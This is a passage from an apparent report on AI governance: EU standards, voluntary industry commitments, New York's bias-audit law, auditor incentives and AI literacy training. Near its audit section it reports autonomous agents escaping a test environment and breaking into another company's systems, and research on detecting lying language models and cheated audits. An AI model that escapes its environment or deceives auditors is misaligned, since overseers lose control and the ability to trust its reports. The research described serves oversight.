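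Suppose the recruiters judge 200 of the 1,000 applicants qualified and the tool shortlists 170 of them, or 85%. Because 200 people is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%, so the true rate could be just below the required 80%. The tool passes if the standard applies only to the measured rate, and fails if the whole interval has to clear 80%. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If 20 of the qualified applicants are over 55 and the tool shortlists 17 of them, the rate is again 85%, but the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. Unless the standard also sets a minimum number of test cases per group, the test provides very little evidence of how the tool treats older applicants.

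A general standard on accuracy has to cover hiring tools, credit scoring and exam marking, so a single pass mark would make no sense. The drafters will probably require each provider to choose a measure, set and justify a pass mark, and document the test. An inspector can check those steps more easily than whether accuracy is "appropriate", but a provider can still choose a pass mark that is easy to meet.

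### Standards for firms and standards for products

A management standard governs how an organisation works. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. A firm that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. This voluntary guidance covers similar practices under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify organisations that follow it.

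To be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a firm pays an outside certifier to read its documents, interview staff and sample records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It covers only the part of the business that the firm put forward, and it confirms that the firm's procedures exist and that staff follow them. A certified firm could still sell a CV screener that misses 40% of qualified applicants, if it had assessed that risk and decided to accept it.

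A product standard specifies what the system itself must achieve, such as a maximum error rate or resistance to a certain kind of attack. Product standards work well for toys and kettles because these products behave much the same in every home. An AI system's performance depends on who uses it and on whom, so a product standard for AI is harder to write and goes out of date sooner. Management standards avoid this difficulty by leaving the hard judgements to the firm.

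The EU could have saved years by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's duty to run a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". In ISO's general vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm. A firm can reduce the risk to its own objectives by buying insurance against lawsuits, which does nothing for a wrongly rejected applicant. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also make firms assess effects on individuals and society, so the gap is narrower in practice than the definitions suggest.)

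### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The AI Act borrows its method from European product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. It did so for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
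2. Experts draft the standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend and advise, but do not vote or draft.
3. Anyone interested can comment on the finished draft. The members of CEN and CENELEC then vote on it, and the two organisations publish the standard.
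4. Commission officials review the standard against the Act and a checklist. For example, they check that others can reproduce its tests and that its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step gives the standard legal force. A provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Once a standard on accuracy has this status, the maker of a CV screener that meets it no longer has to convince an inspector that its own accuracy test is adequate, and the inspector has to show that the tool breaks the law despite passing. Providers may demonstrate compliance in some other way, but few will want the extra legal risk.

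CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the AI standards by August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In October 2025 the two organisations took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. The organisations also cut some of the stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reports. The delay to the standards was one reason the EU postponed the AI Act's duties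 for high-risk systems.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it governs how a provider organises its work and keeps its documents. A company that follows it can presume that it meets the Act's quality management duty, but still has no agreed test of whether, for example, its CV screener is accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything". When EN 18286 came out, the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to follow.

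### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the drafting process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for, and that consultants do not have to disclose their clients. If so, the companies that must obey the standards help to decide how strict those standards are. The CV screener's 80% pass mark is an example of what is being decided. Engineers can measure how many qualified applicants the tool misses, but setting the limit is a political decision, which a private committee may end up making under this system.

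The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. This is weak evidence, because the Commission has no official figures and can see only which national body appointed each expert, and the "independents" may include some of the consultants the complaint was about. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for the time can do far more drafting than a volunteer.

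Groups outside industry have some power on the committee. A body representing small businesses leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Their budgets are small, though. The EU gives ANEC an average of about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, which has to cover standards of every kind, not just AI.

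The Commission's main defence is that regulators need industry's knowledge. Writing a workable test requires people who have built such systems, and many of them work for AI companies. The Commission argues that applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers entirely. The need for expertise is a good reason to include companies when the committee drafts a test, but a weaker one for letting them influence the pass mark. The Commission had enough expertise to review every draft and reject ISO/IEC 42001, so it could probably set the most contested thresholds itself. The Act allows it to issue its own "common specifications" where standards fall short, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

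The need for expertise doesn't justify the secrecy either, since experts can contribute just as much if the public knows who employs them. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

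### A code in place of a standard

The standards that JTC 21 is drafting are for high-risk systems, so they do not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Under the Act, providers may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with those duties until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and later endorsed it.

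The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A provider that signs it writes a framework for assessing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and decides in advance what level of risk it will not accept. It tests its models against that framework and reports serious incidents. As with a management standard, the chapter's effect depends largely on the limits each company sets for itself.

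The code carries less legal weight than a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, so signing the code does not shift the burden of proof onto the regulator. Signing is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both are still bound by the Act, but have to show in some other way that they comply.

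### Do standards and promises change conduct?

Nobody yet knows whether the AI Act's standards reduce harm, but older fields of regulation offer some evidence. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied 14 US states that required factories to plan how they would prevent pollution, without telling them what to do or how much to cut. She compared about 31,000 plants in those states and elsewhere. Toxic releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years.

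Certification to a general quality standard appears to do less for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian employers that had adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001 with similar employers that had not. The adopters' sales and employment grew faster. The adopters also became slightly more likely to report no injuries, but there was no evidence that their total injury costs changed.

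Both findings probably carry over to AI to some extent. A planning duty can work where firms have cheap fixes they never looked for, and AI providers surely have some, such as removing a feature that marks applicants down for career gaps. But the factories had to report their releases in pounds every year in a public register. Providers of hiring software publish no comparable figure for the harm they do, so they can satisfy a planning duty on paper much more easily. The ISO 9001 result also suggests that firms may improve their quality management under EN 18286 without their products harming fewer people.

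Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show how good paperwork and poor safety can coexist. In the model, a provider chooses how well to document its system and how much to spend on making it safer. Customers insist on a minimum of documentation, and a regulator can punish harm only if it has evidence. The provider then documents exactly the minimum, and chooses its level of safety by a rule that is roughly:

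reduction in harm = (penalty ÷ cost of safety) × exposure to detection

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the system does harm with probability 0.6 if the provider does nothing, and the penalty and the cost are equal. When customers find it very hard to switch to a competitor, they have little reason to monitor the system. Exposure is then 0.23, so the probability of harm falls only to 0.37. Easier switching makes monitoring more worthwhile and lowers the probability to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These numbers were chosen for illustration, and real audits will not eliminate harm. The provider's documentation is identical in all three cases, so a customer who looked only at the paperwork could not tell them apart.

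In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as having outsiders probe their models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for proof of each. The companies scored 53.3% on average, with Apple lowest at 13.3% and OpenAI highest at 83.3%.

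Companies did best where disclosure also suited them commercially. All 16 described what their models can do, which helps sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right given its scores for individual companies.) The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate either, and most of those companies passed by default.

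The scores measure what companies disclose and may understate what they do. A company can protect its model weights well and have good reason to say little about how. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments, so a score of 53% does not show that the commitments achieved anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments were a better fit with their existing practices.

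### The White House Accord

The 2023 commitments were vague, and the White House created no way to check them. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises, suited to each kind of company, that the public can verify. The Trump administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) follows this advice only in part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not join.

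The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, all of it voluntary, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Accord originally had no dates. After the companies met the administration's AI task force in December, the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

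| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The best argument for this approach is its speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas Europe took more than three years to go from the Commission's first request to one harmonised standard. A government can also turn promises into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. Critics doubt that the Accord will restrain anyone in the meantime. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating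 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January anyone will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the timetable doesn't specify what they must examine. Auditors need a standard to compare a company's conduct with, but the minimum standards are internal and due a month after the auditors start, so a company could get a clean report just for meeting requirements it chose itself.

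## Audits and public disclosure

The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors, and New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something meets standards set beforehand. An auditor of an AI system needs access to the system, data to test it on and a criterion to judge it by. Access ranges from sending the system inputs and reading its outputs to inspecting the calculations inside the model. The data can be records of real decisions or invented test cases. The criterion can be a legal limit, a technical standard or the company's own policy.

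The auditor then writes a report, and its value depends on who reads it. A company's own staff can audit a system and find faults before launch, but Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see the results and do not find such audits credible. External auditors, such as specialist firms, regulators and academics, are more credible but usually start with less information.

Publishing an audit can reduce harm in two ways. Users can avoid the worst systems, as job seekers might avoid an employer whose software favours men, or firms can fix their systems to protect their reputations. The first works only if users find the report, understand it and have an alternative, which someone who needs a job may not have. The second can work with far fewer readers, since a firm may act if one journalist or one large customer reads the report.

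### A bias audit, step by step

Suppose that 500 men and 400 women apply for jobs through a CV screener, which advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women to an interview. A bias audit compares the two rates:

men's selection rate = 200 ÷ 500 = 40%

women's selection rate = 120 ÷ 400 = 30%

impact ratio = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts the group at a disadvantage. The screener falls below this threshold but would have met it by advancing eight more women. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone doesn't determine whether a selection method illegally discriminates.

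With this many applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The screener therefore very likely favours men, but its long-run ratio could be above or below 0.8. At the same rates, the auditor would need more than 7,000 applicants for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

The gap could also come from the jobs that men and women apply for. In the table below, the screener selects men and women at the same rate within each job, but the combined ratio is 0.75 because most of the women applied for the job with the lower selection rate.

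| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop assistant | 180 of 400 (45%) | 72 of 160 (45%) |
| Office assistant | 20 of 100 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

An impact ratio also does not show whether the applicants were equally qualified or whether the screener chose the right people. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0. The ratio does not show how the human recruiters did before the employer bought the tool, either. If their ratio was 0.6, the screener is an improvement.

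### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It binds employers and employment agencies but not the software companies that build the tools, most of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must:

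- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool
- tell applicants and staff who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess
- explain what data the tool collects, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request.

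The notice must let candidates ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but not by age or disability. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the official ratio is 1.0, which means the two groups have equal rates. But if the top 100 applicants are 70 men and 30 women, and only they are interviewed, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

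Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but note that the law is unclear about whether violations multiply with the number of tools, job adverts or applicants.

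In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants cannot see how they weight the tool's output against other factors. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same CV screener. One bases 40% of its decision on the score, 35% on experience and 25% on a test, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 35% and experience 40%, so it needs none, even though the software ranks applicants the same way.

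The definition was wider at first. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed it until most companies considered their tools exempt.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had found 18 bias audits (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Eleven employers had published both.

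The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not use automated tools, and some may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their tools fell outside the law's definition. Others may have posted an audit where nobody could find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The count of notices is probably also too low, because employers may send them by email or post and the students did not submit applications.

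Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell how many of the others the law covers. Without that number, nobody can calculate the compliance rate, let alone how much the law raised it.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas an employer that posts no audit risks at most a modest fine, which the city may never impose. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some also said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below four-fifths. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low. One would expect this difference if employers published mainly good results, but it doesn't prove that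 they do.

The students' experience casts doubt on the idea that job seekers will avoid biased tools. They often clicked through more than 15 pages of an employer's website without finding an audit, and none of the audits they did find explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one.

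Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the small share of low ratios in the earlier study, since one report can contain dozens of ratios. Low ratios in tiny groups also mean little. In the example tables in the city's rules, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would raise it to 0.90. For this reason, auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but then the audit does not protect those groups.

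Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each ratio. Suppose, for example, that the CV screener above had another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 120 of 500 women, or 24%, and the ratio is 0.60. If it advanced them all, the rate is 44% and the ratio is 1.10. The true ratio is almost certainly between these extremes, but the audit cannot show where. For 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check this way, the lower bound was below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

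Some audits contain little data from the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains none of its own data. The rules also allow test data when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats real people.

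### Enforcement since 2023

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In June 2025 its then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had not received many complaints.

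The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency chose the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells such audits.) The sample therefore left out employers that ignored the law altogether.

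The agency had received two complaints in two years, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives one reason. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right agency. The helpline sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also seldom know that software ranked them, so even a helpline that directed every call correctly would probably have brought in few complaints.

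The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. Closer reviews will therefore help mostly where an employer has already posted an audit.

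The agency has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws, but no published fine under Local Law 144 seems to have followed so far.

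Other legislatures have been slow to copy the audit duty. Connecticut passed a law, in force from October 2027, that borrows from New York's but requires employers only to notify applicants and staff. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that Connecticut's courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Because a good test helps employers in court, this gives them a reason to test their tools privately, and it may do more to encourage testing than a duty to publish would.

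### When naming products did work

An older case shows that publicity can change products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese developer of Face++. All three programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

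*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

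All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first study's publication, and their errors fell most for the group that had the highest error rates. In the second test, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the named companies had before the publicity, which suggests that the publicity made the difference. The evidence is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they may have been improving too. The second test also used the same photographs, so some of the gain might not carry over to other faces. It measured only accuracy, and a more accurate face-analysis program can still hurt people if someone uses it for surveillance.

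Naming the companies probably worked because the researchers controlled the whole process. They could buy access to the products like any other customer, so no company could exempt itself or hide a bad result. They tested every product on the same photographs with known answers, which made the companies easy to rank. People can understand without statistics that a program misjudges a third of darker-skinned women. The companies could fix the fault with better training data, and their business customers could switch to a competitor.

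Under New York's law, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, chooses the auditor and posts the result on its own website. There is no common test for comparing tools. The law places no duty on the software company, which could fix the tool for all its customers at once. A public register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would at least make results easier to find and harder to alter unnoticed. A standard test set for CV screeners would do more, because it would let people compare tools, as the parliamentary photographs did for face analysis.

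### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial stake in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared that tools "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

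The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their emissions, which the experiment measured directly. Nothing in the design is specific to factories, so a city or national regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way and charge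 employers a fee to cover the cost.

### How much access, data and computing power auditors need

An independent auditor can still fail if the company controls what the auditor can see. Groves and colleagues found that auditors in New York struggled to get data from both employers and software vendors. Audits of the most advanced models face the same problem. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

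Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe this investigation and measure how much different resources help an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, how many queries they could make, and how much of the audited model they could see.

Data mattered most for measuring bias. The simulated auditors estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups. For reasonably large auditors, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap between two groups' results is visible in the results themselves, so an auditor of hiring software gains more from complete applicant records than from the vendor's code.

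Access mattered far more when the company might cheat. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different input. For example, a vendor could answer a query about a woman's CV with the result for a similar man's. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than a coin toss, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, however many queries they made. Their average rose to about 0.7 as they gained access to the model's raw scores and then its inner layers. These were small artificial models with five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial products. The coin-toss result probably would, because an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell a plausible false one from a true one.

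In the third task, the auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' inner layers, they scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and access to one inner layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they scored 0.98. Deeper layers added little for most of the models. Goyal and colleagues infer that companies and auditors could bargain, with a company providing more data to make up for some of the access it refuses to give for fear of exposing trade secrets.

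The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra data sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they had learned features specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who has practised on models instructed to lie may miss a model that lies for some other reason, even with all the access and data the company can provide.

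## Training the people who use AI

An audit can show how often a CV screener is wrong, but someone still has to notice and correct its mistakes about particular applicants. A recruiter can do this only if she suspects that a score may be wrong, knows how to check it, and has the time to do so and permission to overrule the tool. Training can teach her to question scores and some of what she needs to know to check them, but her employer has to give her the time and permission.

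Good training would lead users to accept an AI system's correct output and reject its errors. This is harder than making people more cautious, because a user who distrusts everything also rejects good advice.

### Why both kinds of error matter

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates the four outcomes that are possible when a person makes a decision with AI advice:

| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
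| --- | --- | --- |
| The user follows it | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| The user rejects it | Under-reliance | Wrong advice avoided |

Rejecting wrong advice gives a user the right answer in a yes-or-no task, but when there are more than two options, she still has to find it herself.

Suppose that a hospital's diagnostic program is right in 90 of 100 cases. Doctors accept 6 of the 10 wrong suggestions and reject 9 of the 90 correct ones, so they make 15 errors. After a course on the dangers of AI, they accept only 3 wrong suggestions but reject 18 correct ones, and now make 21 errors. A researcher who counted only over-reliance would report that the course had halved it. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the overall effect is:

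change in error rate = (1 − *w*) × rise in under-reliance − *w* × fall in over-reliance

In the example this is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, or six more errors per 100 cases. General suspicion therefore adds more errors the more accurate the AI system is. The formula weights both kinds of error equally, but one is often worse than the other. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so a hospital might reasonably accept some extra under-reliance.

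Real people also make this trade-off between resisting wrong AI advice and accepting correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts on an art task with participants in a professional dermatology task. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the dermatology participants kept their answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% in the art task. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. Within the art task, people who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct.

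Under-reliance may also explain why accurate models sometimes help experts so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

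### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has two provisions on the people who use AI. Its literacy article covers the staff of every provider and deployer, including those who use an ordinary office chatbot, while its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems.

Since the amendment of July 2026 softened the literacy article, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives three reasons for the change in its recitals: a strict duty did not suit every organisation, it burdened small firms in particular, and literacy should be a priority whether or not the law provides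 for penalties.

The amended duty is easy to satisfy. A supermarket chain that emails its recruiters a ten-page guide has arguably taken a measure, even if nobody reads it. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance, which may determine how much employers do. The older wording required a "sufficient" level of literacy but did not define it. Strict enforcement might mostly have produced certificates rather than better literacy, because there is little evidence that standard courses work.

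Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the provider builds the means of oversight and the deployer staffs it. The overseers need competence, authority, training and support. For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception weakens the rule considerably, because mistaken matches can do great damage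 in those fields.

Inspectors will find these duties difficult to check, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. They can see whether a screen has an override button, but not whether a recruiter is aware of her own bias. Records of overrides help only a little, because if a recruiter overrules the tool in 1% of cases, the tool may be very accurate or she may not be paying attention.

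The United States has chosen voluntary guidance. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent an AI Literacy Framework to state workforce agencies, community colleges and job centres to help them design courses. *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace* (Howell, 2026) describes the framework's five subjects: how AI works, common uses at work, effective prompting, evaluating output, and responsible and secure use. The framework also sets out seven teaching principles, including learning by doing. Howell supports this approach because she thinks that the risks come from inappropriate use and that education addresses them better than regulation does. She mentions a report by the consultancy Deloitte for an Australian government department, in which unchecked AI use left invented citations. The error cost the firm up to A$300,000 in fees.

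### What short courses have achieved

A course on prompting may make people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers asked 373 of them to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most. The spreadsheet deliberately looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Given all the material, GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion.

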